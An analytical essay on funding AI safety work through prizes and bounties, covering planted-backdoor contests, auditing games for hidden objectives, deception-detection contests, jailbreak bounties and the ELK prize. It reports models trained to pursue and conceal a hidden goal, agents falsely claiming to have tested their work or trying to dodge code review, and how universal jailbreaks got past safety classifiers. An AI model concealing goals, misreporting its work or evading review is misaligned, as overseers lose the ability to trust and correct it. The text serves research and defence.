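ARC could score its contest because anyone who runs a small random network enough times gets very close to the right answer. But running a language model many times doesn't settle whether it has a hidden goal. If an auditor reports one, the evidence may be a strange conversation that doesn't show that the model has one.

When success is hard to verify, organisers can hide a flaw in a model and ask entrants to find it. The judge then only has to check whether an entrant found the flaw, and should rarely pay for a failed entry.

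In most of these contests, the organisers plant a backdoor, also called a trojan, which is a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

### How organisers set up the test

A careful organiser has six jobs, roughly in this order:

1. Train the behaviour into a copy of an ordinary model.
2. Confirm that the behaviour appears when it should, and that it stays away for near misses of the trigger and in the original model.
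3. Publish a cryptographic commitment to the answer, so that nobody can change it later.
4. Add clean models as decoys.
5. Decide what entrants may use, such as conversations with the model, its internal activity, its training data or the original model.
6. Score false alarms as well as finds.

In July 2026, the security research firm Vulcora ran a contest using seven small models that looked statistically alike (*A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*). One was a teaching example with a published trigger, five were decoys, and one had a secret trigger sentence that entrants had to recover.

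To make a commitment, organisers combine the answer with a long random number, run the result through a hash function (a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse), and publish the output. After the contest they reveal the answer and the random number, and anyone can repeat the calculation. The random number stops entrants from running likely answers through the function until one matches. According to the model card for Vulcora's *protora-mbd-challenge-3*, the commitment also covered the digital fingerprints of all seven model files, so the firm could not have swapped the models either.

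This solves part of the hold-up problem, because organisers who don't want to pay can't invent a different answer. But a commitment only proves what flaw the organisers meant to plant, and the model may behave differently.

Vulcora was right to ask for the exact sentence. If it had paid people for naming the backdoored model, anyone could have guessed among the six candidates and had a one-in-six chance of winning.

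Decoys matter even more if the funder wants a tool that developers will use afterwards. Suppose a tool flags 80% of flawed models and 10% of clean ones. In a contest where half the models are flawed, 89% of its alarms are correct. If a developer uses it on models of which one in a hundred is flawed, only about 7% of its alarms are correct. Organisers should therefore report separately how often a tool flags flawed models and how often it flags clean ones, and they should use many decoys. With only five, this tool would have a 59% chance of flagging none of them.

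### Anthropic's auditing game

In the best-known test of this kind, Anthropic's researchers trained a model in 2025 with a hidden objective instead of a trigger. They then asked four teams that did not know the objective to investigate the model. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes the results.

The hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the AI systems that rate another model's answers during training. Anthropic's researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models really make these errors, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model began exploiting the others too. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly favour them, so the researchers could be fairly confident that the model was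 pursuing high scores. They also trained the model not to reveal this objective.

After an open-ended investigation, each team learned one of the 52 behaviours. It then had to explain the cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. Three of the four teams identified the errors in reward models as the cause and produced the list. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

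Access to the data made the game much easier, because a small part of the data described the reward models' supposed errors. Once a team found those documents, it could read the list of errors or ask the model about them. The best-performing team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. The researcher used a sparse autoencoder to search for internal features related to worrying AI behaviour, which led to the documents.

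Anthropic's researchers then tried an ordinary search of the training data with the same phrase and found the documents just as easily, so the result was a smaller success for interpretability than it had seemed. They could compare the two methods because they knew which documents were the right ones. In a harder version, they started from a recipe with unwanted chocolate in it. Searching the data for similar text returned only other recipes, but the autoencoder also showed features about reward models' errors. By switching these features on and off, the researchers confirmed that the features caused the model to add chocolate.

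The game was a research exercise, but a funder could easily use its scoring for a prize. A list of 52 behaviours would let the funder give partial credit to an entrant who understood half the problem. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that four teams are far too few to show which auditing method is best.

### Earlier trojan contests and AuditBench

Security researchers were already holding contests with planted flaws. The Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), which offered $50,000, had a track in which entrants planted the flaws themselves. They submitted networks with trojans, the organisers ran several detectors on these and on clean networks, and the entries that were hardest to detect won. A funder could use a track like this to find out which detectors are easy to fool before paying for better ones.

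The 2023 edition moved to language models. Entrants knew which outputs the organisers had planted and had to find the triggers. The leading teams had little trouble finding inputs that produced those outputs, but they scored only about 0.16 out of 1 for recovering the intended triggers, roughly the score for submitting plausible sentences at random. Many different inputs can make a large model produce any given output, so producing the planted output doesn't prove that an entrant has found the planted trigger.

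In a 2024 contest, the triggers worked like a master password that made otherwise safe models answer harmful requests. Entrants received several models with different triggers, and some narrowed the search by comparing the models, which a developer with one suspicious model can't do.

AuditBench, released in 2026, turned auditing games into a reusable test. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, that the models don't disclose when asked. AuditBench measured how often an AI agent found the behaviour using different auditing tools. Some tools that worked well in isolation didn't help the agent. Success also depended heavily on how the behaviour was trained in. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from examples of it.

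A funder can also pay researchers to remove a planted flaw without asking them to find it. The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) scored entries by the geometric mean of how well they suppressed a backdoor and how useful the model remained, so nobody could win by making the model useless. The winning team scored 91 out of 100 overall, but 76 on the hardest of the six tasks.

### The Jane Street puzzle

Jane Street launched its $50,000 puzzle in February 2026, after planting backdoors in four models. The warm-up was a version of Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on one good graphics card. The other three were versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and takes up more than 600 gigabytes. Entrants could download all four, or use an online service to send prompts to the large models and read their internal activity.

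Around 100 people submitted entries.

| Model | Planted trigger | Planted behaviour | People who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | Recites the golden ratio in words | About 15 |
| Model 1 | A starting grid for the Game of Life, in which cells live or die by fixed rules | Works out the next grid | 3 |
| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |

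Jane Street gave these results in a statement to entrants when it announced the winners on 12 May. Kruger (2026) quotes from the statement in a correction to *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, and another entrant, tushard, summarises it in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*.

The successful methods relied on comparing a model with its original version. For the warm-up, entrants exaggerated the differences until the model recited the golden ratio without any trigger, which strongly hinted at what to look for. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how saladino93 solved model 1 on the last day of the contest. The altered parts of the model seemed to respond to dots and the letter O, and Google's Gemini suggested the Game of Life, while Claude and ChatGPT missed the pattern.

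The warm-up trigger was much broader than Jane Street intended, and just mentioning pi often worked. After the announcement, an entrant tested the official answer and reported the results in a support thread run by a Jane Street employee (ricsonc, in *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*). Strings of pi's digits produced the golden ratio in only 8 of about 1,200 random samples, and never when the model always chose its most likely next word. Casual remarks about pi worked better. Saladino93 had noticed early on that questions about pi triggered the behavior, but kept looking because so many variations worked that the true trigger still seemed to be missing.

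A contest that paid only for the exact digits would reject people who had correctly worked out what the model does. It would be fairer to pay anyone whose input reliably produces the planted output in the contest model but not in the original. Organisers can also test many near misses before launch and, if any of them work, retrain the model or change the official answer.

Entrants found plenty of other strange behaviour. The large models claimed to be Claude if someone greeted them by that name, and model 3 sometimes broke into German. Jane Street listed both as false positives. Tushard found that a few harmless-looking opening lines made model 1 write code that checked passwords insecurely, while very similar lines did not. This wasn't the planted answer, and the original DeepSeek model might do the same. But a safety team would probably be more interested in insecure code than in the Game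 of Life. A contest could offer small separate awards for unplanted flaws that the organisers can reproduce.

### A confident wrong answer

On 23 March, seven weeks before the announcement, Kruger claimed to have solved all three large models and the warm-up. Kruger's evidence was that each model normally refused requests to write "I hate you" a hundred times, but agreed when given the supposed trigger. Kruger had also recorded more than 5,000 tests, analysed the models' weights on rented hardware and consulted a panel of five AI models on strategy. Someone replied that Kruger had completely solved the challenge.

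Every answer was wrong, and after the announcement Kruger said so publicly and left the original post up as a record. The models had been playing along with role-play prompts, as many chatbots do, and Kruger had not run enough comparison prompts to see how common this was. Kruger had also seen the dots and Os in model 1, but had filtered them out as noise.

A panel of experts without an answer key might well have paid for this work, because the report was detailed, the behaviour was repeatable, and several methods seemed to support the claim. Jane Street had planted the answers, so it could reject the claim without having to argue about what the evidence meant.

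More careful controls help but may not be enough. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon describes two friends who ran the same trigger search on models without planted backdoors and found no reliable triggers. Three separate methods pointed to the same answer for model 3, but nobody has confirmed it, and their answer for model 1 does not match Jane Street's.

Kruger also tried to solve the puzzle by researching its creators, looking into one creator's favourite bands and a deleted code repository. These clues were misleading, but in another contest the same approach might win a prize without teaching anyone how to audit a model. Organisers could prevent this by choosing triggers at random from a large, varied list.

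The two unsolved models are harder to interpret. The backdoors may have been beyond current methods, but entrants also had trouble using the models. The online service was slow and had daily limits. Tushard's tests on model 3 stalled repeatedly, and saladino93 spent a few hundred euros on rented computing after the service for that model stopped working. A funder that wants to compare auditing methods needs to give everyone reliable access, or the results will partly reflect who can afford the hardware.

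One advantage of Jane Street keeping the last two answers secret is that the models can still serve as a test. A funder could offer a standing prize for solving them, with a new commitment to the answers and a working service.

### Paying people to plant as well as to find

Planting flaws well takes skill, and the organisers may not be the best people to do it. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, has supported a lie-detection contest that pays separate teams to create the deception. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* reports that researchers there voted on about 30 ways to test deception detectors and put this kind of two-sided contest among the most informative.

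The teams that build detectors don't know which lies they will face because, as Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* explains, they have to show that their tools can reveal deception nobody has described to them in advance.

The contest combines push and pull funding in stages. Under the terms in Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*, the organisers first choose teams from written proposals and give each one $10,000 plus up to $2,000 of computing. Each team agrees with the organisers on a specification for a dataset of conversations in which models lie or tell the truth, and receives a milestone payment of $15,000 if it delivers what was agreed. Detector teams then compete for a share of $50,000, ranked by their average performance on hidden conversations. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), the contest's website, reports that nine teams produced datasets. If all nine received the full amount,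 the datasets cost $225,000 in cash, over four times the prize money for detecting the lies.

That ratio seems reasonable, because the quality of the hidden tests limits what anyone can learn from the contest. A funder with a fixed budget would probably do better spending money on a wider variety of lies for the tests than doubling the prizes. But the tests become less useful once the organisers publish them, because later entrants can fit their detectors to them.

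Schmidt Sciences also has a grant programme, which offers $300,000 to $1 million per project for detecting deceptive behaviour in language models and steering them away from it. Staff and outside reviewers choose among proposals, and the projects last one to three years. Recipients don't have to enter the contest or reach a target. The programme is a pilot, and signs of meaningful progress could lead to a much larger investment. Schmidt Sciences could use hidden tests like those in the contest to help judge that progress.

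The correct answers in this contest are less certain than in a backdoor puzzle. The organisers count a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, and they infer what it believes from its answers when nothing is pushing it to lie. For example, a model would be lying if it had just seen its code fail a test and then reported that the code works. These labels are sensible, but they could be wrong if the organisers misjudge what the model believes.

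Another difficulty is that entrants can detect falsehoods without detecting lies. EleutherAI, which entered a team, had a small, trusted model answer the question itself, then check the suspect model's reply for false claims. EleutherAI measured the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest statement, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The method reached 0.926 on the practice data without access to the suspect model's internals. Adding information from those internals raised this only to 0.945.

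The practice results suggest that looking inside a model adds a little to what an auditor can learn by reading, at least with EleutherAI's approach. But a small trusted model can't check facts that only a much more capable model knows. A better test of the internal methods would use lies about subjects that the trusted model can't judge.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

A funder ultimately wants tools that find flaws nobody put there. Skill at finding something planted deliberately, such as the Game of Life in a language model, may not carry over to that task.

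Planted flaws can be unrealistically easy to find. Jane Street changed only certain parts of each model, and entrants could find those changes by subtracting the original model. In ordinary training, a flaw develops alongside everything else the model learns, so the same subtraction would show a huge number of mostly harmless changes. Saladino93 considers it an open question whether anyone could have solved the puzzle without the original models.

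Anthropic's model had a similar weakness. When researchers gave it an empty prompt, it mentioned reward models' errors in 2.4% of its outputs. One of the researchers said in a comment that this was a side effect of how they had trained it, and that the rate would have been around zero if they had mixed the planted documents into the model's original training data. Techniques that extract hidden information from a model may have benefited from the same side effect.

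A detector that works on one kind of planted lie may not work on another. The contest's basic method, in which a small model judges the conversation, scored 0.96 on one set of practice lies and between 0.53 and 0.61 on the other, depending on the suspect model. EleutherAI also tested five linear probes, which are simple formulas for detecting lies from a model's internal activity. Each probe gave significantly reversed results on at least one unfamiliar dataset, tending to rate honest statements as more deceptive than lies.

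But planted flaws can also be unrealistically hard to find. Vulcora reported that every published scanner that could run on its models missed the backdoor, and announced after the contest that the backdoored model had looked the least suspicious of the seven (Vulcora). The firm says its backdoor lacks the statistical signature that training normally leaves and that the scanners look for. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce an exact secret sentence without leaving that signature, so a tool that failed Vulcora's test might still be good at finding accidental flaws.

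There is some evidence that the skill carries over. In a discussion of the warm-up model (fremko, in *Warmup task*), an entrant described gradually exaggerating the changes Jane Street had made. At first the model claimed to be Claude, and with stronger exaggeration it recited the golden ratio. The same technique therefore exposed both the planted golden ratio and a false identity that nobody seems to have intended. Another entrant thought the false identity came from training on text that Claude had written. This is only one case, though, and the false identity was easy to find without the technique, since saying "Hello Claude" was enough.

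The flaw in Anthropic's game was also closer to a natural one than a secret password is. The researchers directly trained only some of the 52 behaviours, and the model extended the pattern to the rest. Developers worry that a model may pick up an accidental goal in much the same way, by learning a general motive from a few rewarded examples and applying it where nobody expected. Researchers have also found "natural trojans" in models that nobody tampered with, where some input happens to have the same effect as a planted trigger. Practice on planted triggers seems directly relevant to flaws of that kind.

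Failing to find an easy planted flaw is strong evidence against a tool, but finding one is only weak evidence that the tool would find a natural flaw. A funder could therefore use planted flaws to eliminate bad tools cheaply, but would need other evidence before relying on the tools that pass.

### Measuring whether the skill carries over

The most direct test would use flaws that developers have already discovered by other means. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. Developers presumably have many earlier model versions with less famous problems. They could mix these with later versions in which they had fixed the flaws, and give auditors access to them all without naming the flaws. The auditors would have to finalise their tools beforehand.

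A funder could then compare how many planted and natural flaws each tool finds. If the tools that find the most planted flaws also find the most natural ones, the funder can keep paying for results on planted flaws, which are much easier to produce in quantity. It should stop paying for those results if the two rankings are unrelated.

This would take many cases. With 40 natural flaws, the margin of error on a 50% detection rate is about 15 percentage points either way, so only large differences between tools would be visible. The collection would also be biased towards flaws that somebody has noticed, and the most important flaws may be those everyone has missed. The "fixed" versions might contain other flaws, so the developers would have to investigate apparent false alarms before penalising anyone.

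Auditors could also make sealed predictions about new models. Each team would examine a model before its release and publish a commitment to its findings, just as organisers commit to their answers. A year later, the funder would pay for predictions that users or other researchers had independently confirmed. Because nobody would have planted the flaws, this would directly test the skill the funder wants. But it would be slow, and developers would have to give outsiders early access. A team that found a dangerous flaw should report it immediately instead of waiting to be paid.

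Organisers can vary how they plant flaws. They could let entrants practise on models that learned a behaviour from documents, then test them on models that learned it from a badly designed reward, which is closer to how accidental flaws arise. A tool that works only on the planting method used in the practice models probably won't work on accidental flaws. A funder could offer a modest prize for passing this test and reserve most of its money for tools that later find accidental flaws that a developer can confirm.

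## Bounties for jailbreaks and other safety failures

AI companies already pay outsiders to find flaws that nobody planted. Their most prominently advertised safety bounties are for universal jailbreaks, each a single method that gets a model to help with a whole range of forbidden requests.

Bounties suit the search for jailbreaks and other safety failures because a company can usually reproduce a failure once somebody reports it, even if it couldn't have predicted it. The company also owns the system, so it can fix the weakness and pay more for serious findings than for trivial ones.

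A charity can fund a bounty, but it can't inspect a company's safeguards or give anyone permission to attack them. It needs the company's cooperation unless it chooses a model that anyone can download.

### How a programme works

The owner of a bounty starts by defining its scope. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered one model in one application, Codex Desktop. Entrants had to find a single prompt that, in a clean chat, got the model to answer five biosafety questions without triggering moderation. In a 2026 bounty that Anthropic ran with the security company Gray Swan, entrants could use other AI models as helpers, but the model under test had to do the key intellectual work. Without that rule, someone could have collected a reward for answers that came from a helper model.

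The owner also needs a way to grade severity. Anthropic has drafted a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It adds up scores for how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The total determines a level from 0 to 4, each several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets level 0 regardless of its other scores. Take Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had got a model to find the flaw before any other tool could. The same jailbreak would get level 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

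This score is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but a bad way to set bounties. A technique gets no points for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work to discover or if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential. If bounties followed the score, the company would pay less for the techniques that are hardest to find and penalise researchers for keeping their findings confidential.

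Next, the owner tries to reproduce the failure. Anthropic's security bounty pays nothing for a report that is too vague to reproduce. This step is harder with language models because the same prompt can produce different answers. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026 and is separate from its biology programme, accepts an attack that hijacks an AI agent only if the attack works at least half the time.

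Payment rules vary. OpenAI's April 2026 terms offered $25,000 only to the first person with a universal jailbreak, so the offer was closer to an absolute prize than a bounty. Someone with a promising approach might give up if they thought a rival was ahead. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme ongoing and raised the reward to $50,000, with smaller awards for partial success at its discretion.

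Participants in OpenAI's programme must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a working jailbreak for biological weapons would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Researchers also need protection, because their account histories will show repeated requests for help with terrible things. Many programmes therefore include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules in good faith. Anthropic's earlier programme for reporting security flaws used a standard version written by HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for other organisations.

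### Anthropic's public challenge

The best-documented example comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The classifiers are separate AI systems that check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. Anthropic first invited experienced jailbreakers to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a method that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

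In February 2025 Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for a week, with eight levels that each posed a question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, in more than 300,000 conversations. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants, one of them a team, did in the last two.

Anthropic used Claude to grade the answers by comparing them with those of a model without safeguards. Anthropic later found that an improved version of the grader would have changed only 0.26% of the decisions. People still had to decide which jailbreaks were universal. They judged one universal, two not universal, and one borderline, because its author had fed the model parts of an answer and changed the method for several questions.

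The company had promised $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak. It paid $55,000 so that all four successful entrants received something. That is about $15 per hour of testing, a tenth of the hourly rate that Chen and colleagues paid safety researchers.

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) opened a later, invitation-only bounty of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet released. In 2026, it tested the cyber safeguards for Claude Fable 5 through its bounty with Gray Swan. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work in the public part. Entrants found two narrow jailbreaks, both for simpler tasks, but no universal one. A private part drew 2,000 submissions and produced no jailbreaks.

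### What an unclaimed bounty shows

Suppose skilled people find a universal jailbreak once every m hours on average, and their chance of success in any hour is constant. The probability that H hours of work find nothing is then

e^(−H/m).

This falls below 5% when m is less than about a third of H. The 3,000 fruitless hours on Anthropic's prototype would therefore suggest that a universal jailbreak takes at least 1,000 hours on average, which would cost $150,000 at $150 an hour. The 1,000 hours on Fable 5's safeguards would support a lower bound of only about 330 hours, or $50,000.

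This is useful to the owner. Anthropic doubts that anyone can completely prevent universal jailbreaks, and wants the remaining ones to be so slow and costly that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

But the chance of success probably isn't constant. All four successes in the week-long public challenge came in the last two days. If each had been equally likely to come at any time, the chance of that would have been (2/7)⁴, about 0.7%. Participants presumably learned from their failures, and the prizes Anthropic announced on the third day may have attracted more effort. If the challenge had ended after five days, Anthropic would have reported that nobody could pass all eight levels.

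Even after a success, the average time needed to find a universal jailbreak remains very uncertain. With one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, the same simple model gives a 95% confidence interval of about 660 to 146,000 hours.

An hour of one person's work may also be worth far more than another's. The public bounty on Fable 5's safeguards averaged one attempt every 36 seconds, so many attempts must have been automated or very brief. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 also reports that specialists at UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single questions about cyberattacks within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one. UK AISI warns against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, partly because it had to adapt its methods to longer tasks. The times are still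 a good reason not to treat 1,000 hours from a crowd as equivalent to 1,000 hours from experts.

People in the public part attacked Claude Opus 4.8, an older model with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, so their results may not transfer perfectly to Fable 5.

A contest is easier than a real attack in some ways. In the 2025 challenge, participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and update the system.

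Estimates from automated attacks have similar limits. FAR.AI's estimate that a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol would cost more than $14,000 applies to someone using its toolkit, which recombines known techniques. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* adds that, for some models, an expert who learned from the results could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Less than three weeks before FAR.AI published its estimate, *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks' unlock dangerous cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6* (Kahn, 2026) reported that British government testers had broken the model's cyber safeguards. OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards in between, but FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak didn't mean that none had ever existed.

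An unclaimed reward is almost no evidence that a system is secure if nobody knows how many people tried to break it. A $25,000 reward with a 5% chance of success is worth $1,250 on average, which pays for about eight hours at $150 an hour. An expert who expects the work to take a month will do something else, and the reward will go unclaimed even if the system is weak. Owners should therefore publish the reward, the number of jailbreaks, and the number of participants, with their hours and experience.

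### Who decides what counts as a failure

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and cited the lack of universal jailbreaks as evidence that its safeguards worked. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

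Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to justify recalling a product. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the technique.

The bounty may have correctly shown that universal jailbreaks were hard to find, but it didn't answer the government's question about a narrower failure. Companies define what counts as a jailbreak, and outsiders often disagree. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model soon after its launch and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 previously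 known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day. Hall writes for 0DIN, which runs its own bounty and has a commercial interest in the subject. But the same tests found 91 working jailbreaks for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7, which also supports Anthropic's claim that it had made a lot of progress.

The definition of a jailbreak can also change quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, the top level on the company's own scale. It also states that everyone can use the new model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Much of what the Amazon researchers reported in June would therefore be ordinary use of the newer model.

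Someone has to decide which failures qualify for a bounty, and the developer often knows the most about what its model can do. But a company also benefits when nobody claims its bounty. Anthropic included testing through its bounty in its 2025 analysis of whether its safeguards were good enough. A company that wanted a reassuring result could set a low reward and a narrow scope, then truthfully report that nobody had won.

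Outside testers such as UK AISI and FAR.AI can limit this problem. Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared severity scale. A charity could help by paying an independent panel to settle disputes and publish statistics after companies have fixed the flaws. That might be a better use of its money than adding to rewards that companies can easily afford to pay themselves.

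### Google, Microsoft and the choice of flaws

Other companies pay mainly for security flaws in AI products. Google opened a separate AI bounty in October 2025, with rewards of up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses for exceptional reports. It covers, for example, attacks that make a product harm a user's account or leak private data. Google excluded jailbreaks and asked people to report them through the product instead, because fixing them usually means studying many examples and retraining the model. Microsoft's bounty for its Copilot assistants also offers up to $30,000 and focuses on security.

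A company can usually fix an ordinary security hole with a specific change to its code, but a change that blocks one jailbreak may miss a slightly different one. Paying for every variation could become expensive without making the model much safer. A company can limit these payments by asking for universal jailbreaks and rejecting variations that unlock only one narrow behaviour.

Gray Swan has used contests to compare products. In spring 2025, it worked with UK AISI on a contest in which people competed for a share of about $170,000 by attacking 22 AI agents across 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 of their 1.8 million attempts got an agent to break its rules, and every agent failed at least some of the time. Because the same crowd attacked all the agents, the organisers could compare their weaknesses more fairly than if each company had run its own contest.

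### Failures that nobody asked the model to commit

In all of these programmes, an attacker tries to make an AI system misbehave. Many alignment researchers are more worried about a system that misbehaves without any attacker. A model with a secret goal might refuse every question about chemical weapons, and a company could pay for jailbreaks for years without discovering the goal.

OpenAI tried to cover more of these failures in an August 2025 contest with a $500,000 prize fund. Entrants looked for unknown problems in gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone could download. The suggested subjects included deception, sabotage, deliberately doing badly on tests, and cheating to get a better score. Anyone could rerun the examples, but OpenAI still needed a jury to assess the more than 600 submissions. The judges considered how severe, broad and novel each problem was, as well as whether it was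 reproducible.

Repeating a conversation shows that a model produces certain words, but not why. A model may make a false statement because it has a hidden goal, is confused, or is playing a role. Kruger's solution to the Jane Street puzzle was wrong even though the behaviour it relied on was repeatable. Demonstrations are therefore much weaker evidence about a model's aims than about whether someone can get dangerous instructions from it.

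A bounty can avoid some of this difficulty by paying for evidence of what a model did, regardless of its motives. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 describes a case where the underlying model falsely said that it had tested its work from end to end. In another, it tried to claim that a human had written its code, to avoid a second review. A company could pay for any ordinary task on which an agent made similar false claims in at least three of ten runs, as long as the instructions didn't invite them. The judge would only need to compare the agent's statements with the record of its actions.

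This would work best for fairly common failures. If an agent sabotages one task in a million, or only when it has access to something valuable, outsiders will probably never see it. The company is more likely to find these cases in its own records. It might give selected researchers access to those records under strict privacy rules, though few companies would want to open them to everyone.

### Paying for flaws does not pay for fixes

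A bounty rewards the person who breaks a safeguard, but someone else has to repair it. Anthropic's new classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. The bounty gave nobody a reason to find a repair without that drawback.

This doesn't matter much if a company already has capable people working on its safeguards, because they can use the new attacks as tests. If nobody knows how to fix the underlying problem, the money might do more good as a grant to someone developing a different kind of safeguard. A funder could also hold a contest for better defences and include attacks from an earlier bounty in the hidden test.

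### Can companies pay enough?

A universal jailbreak could be worth far more than $50,000 to a criminal group that wanted help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI estimated what a jailbreak costs to find, not what anyone would pay for it, so its figures don't show whether this is true.

Companies probably don't need to match criminals' offers. Most people who enter a bounty wouldn't sell a method for building weapons at any price, and many want recognition or enjoy the challenge. A jailbreak may also lose its value to a criminal once the company notices it. The reward mainly has to compete with what skilled people could legally earn from other work.

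A $50,000 bounty may be too low to attract serious attempts. Someone who expects $150 an hour and has a one in ten chance of winning can justify only about 33 hours of work. If a serious attempt takes 200 hours with the same chance of success, the reward would have to be $300,000. Companies could instead pay selected experts for their time and add a smaller reward for success, so that the experts wouldn't bear all the risk of failure.

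### Machine-written reports

Bounties also depend on somebody checking the reports, and AI models have made it very easy to write false ones. The clearest example is curl, a free program that huge numbers of devices use to transfer data. Its bounty had paid more than $100,000 for 87 genuine vulnerabilities since 2019. According to the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, more than 15% of reports used to be genuine, but in 2025 fewer than 5% were. Many of the others described convincing but imaginary flaws that volunteers had to spend hours disproving.

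Stenberg first required people to disclose their use of AI and threatened to ban anyone who sent worthless machine-written reports. When this didn't solve the problem, curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. People could still report flaws, but no longer had a financial reason to send large numbers of guesses.

AI also produced some excellent reports. In autumn 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to examine curl's code, and the project fixed about 50 bugs as a result. But in March 2026 the Internet Bug Bounty, which rewarded people for finding flaws in widely used free software, paused new submissions because researchers using AI were finding real flaws faster than maintainers could fix them.

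Jailbreak bounties are less vulnerable to false reports, because the model's owner can run a submitted prompt and have software grade the answer before anyone reads an explanation. Anthropic's 2025 grader did this in a contest with more than 300,000 conversations. Contests about deception have no equally cheap filter. If each of 600 submissions took two hours to judge, the judging would cost $180,000 at $150 an hour, and machine-written entries could easily multiply that cost. A funder could require every entry to include a script that reproduces the behaviour and have judges read only the entries whose scripts run successfully, but the judges would still have to work out what the behaviour meant.

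## Prizes judged by experts for conceptual problems

Judges of conceptual work usually have to assess an argument that a method would work, often on AI systems nobody has built yet, without a transcript to replay or a model to test. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a prize for this kind of work in January and February 2022, four years before its scored contest. The subject was eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer.

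### The diamond and the tampered camera

A hypothetical AI system guards a diamond in a vault, using controls too complicated for the owner to follow. The owner can only watch through a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and leave the camera showing a fake picture of it. To forecast the fake picture correctly, the predictor must in some sense have inferred that someone would tamper with the camera.

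The owner therefore trains a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Training requires examples with known answers, and the owner can provide these only for break-ins simple enough for a person to understand.

Two very different reporters would do perfectly on those examples. The direct translator translates the predictor's information into an honest answer. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when the owner most needs the truth and has no examples to train on. Collecting more examples doesn't help much, because both reporters give the same answer in every case that people can label correctly.

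ARC wanted a training method that would produce the direct translator even in the worst case. It treated the search as a game in which a builder proposes a method and a breaker describes a possible world where the method would produce a human simulator. When the contest opened, ARC had broken every method it had thought of, though it accepted that the worlds it used to break them might never come up in practice.

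### A narrower test than solving the problem

Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* considered a method eligible if it survived every counterexample that ARC had already published, so refuting it would require a new counterexample. This was an easier test than solving ELK, which would have been a hopeless target for a prize because the only sign of success would be that nobody had found a counterexample yet.

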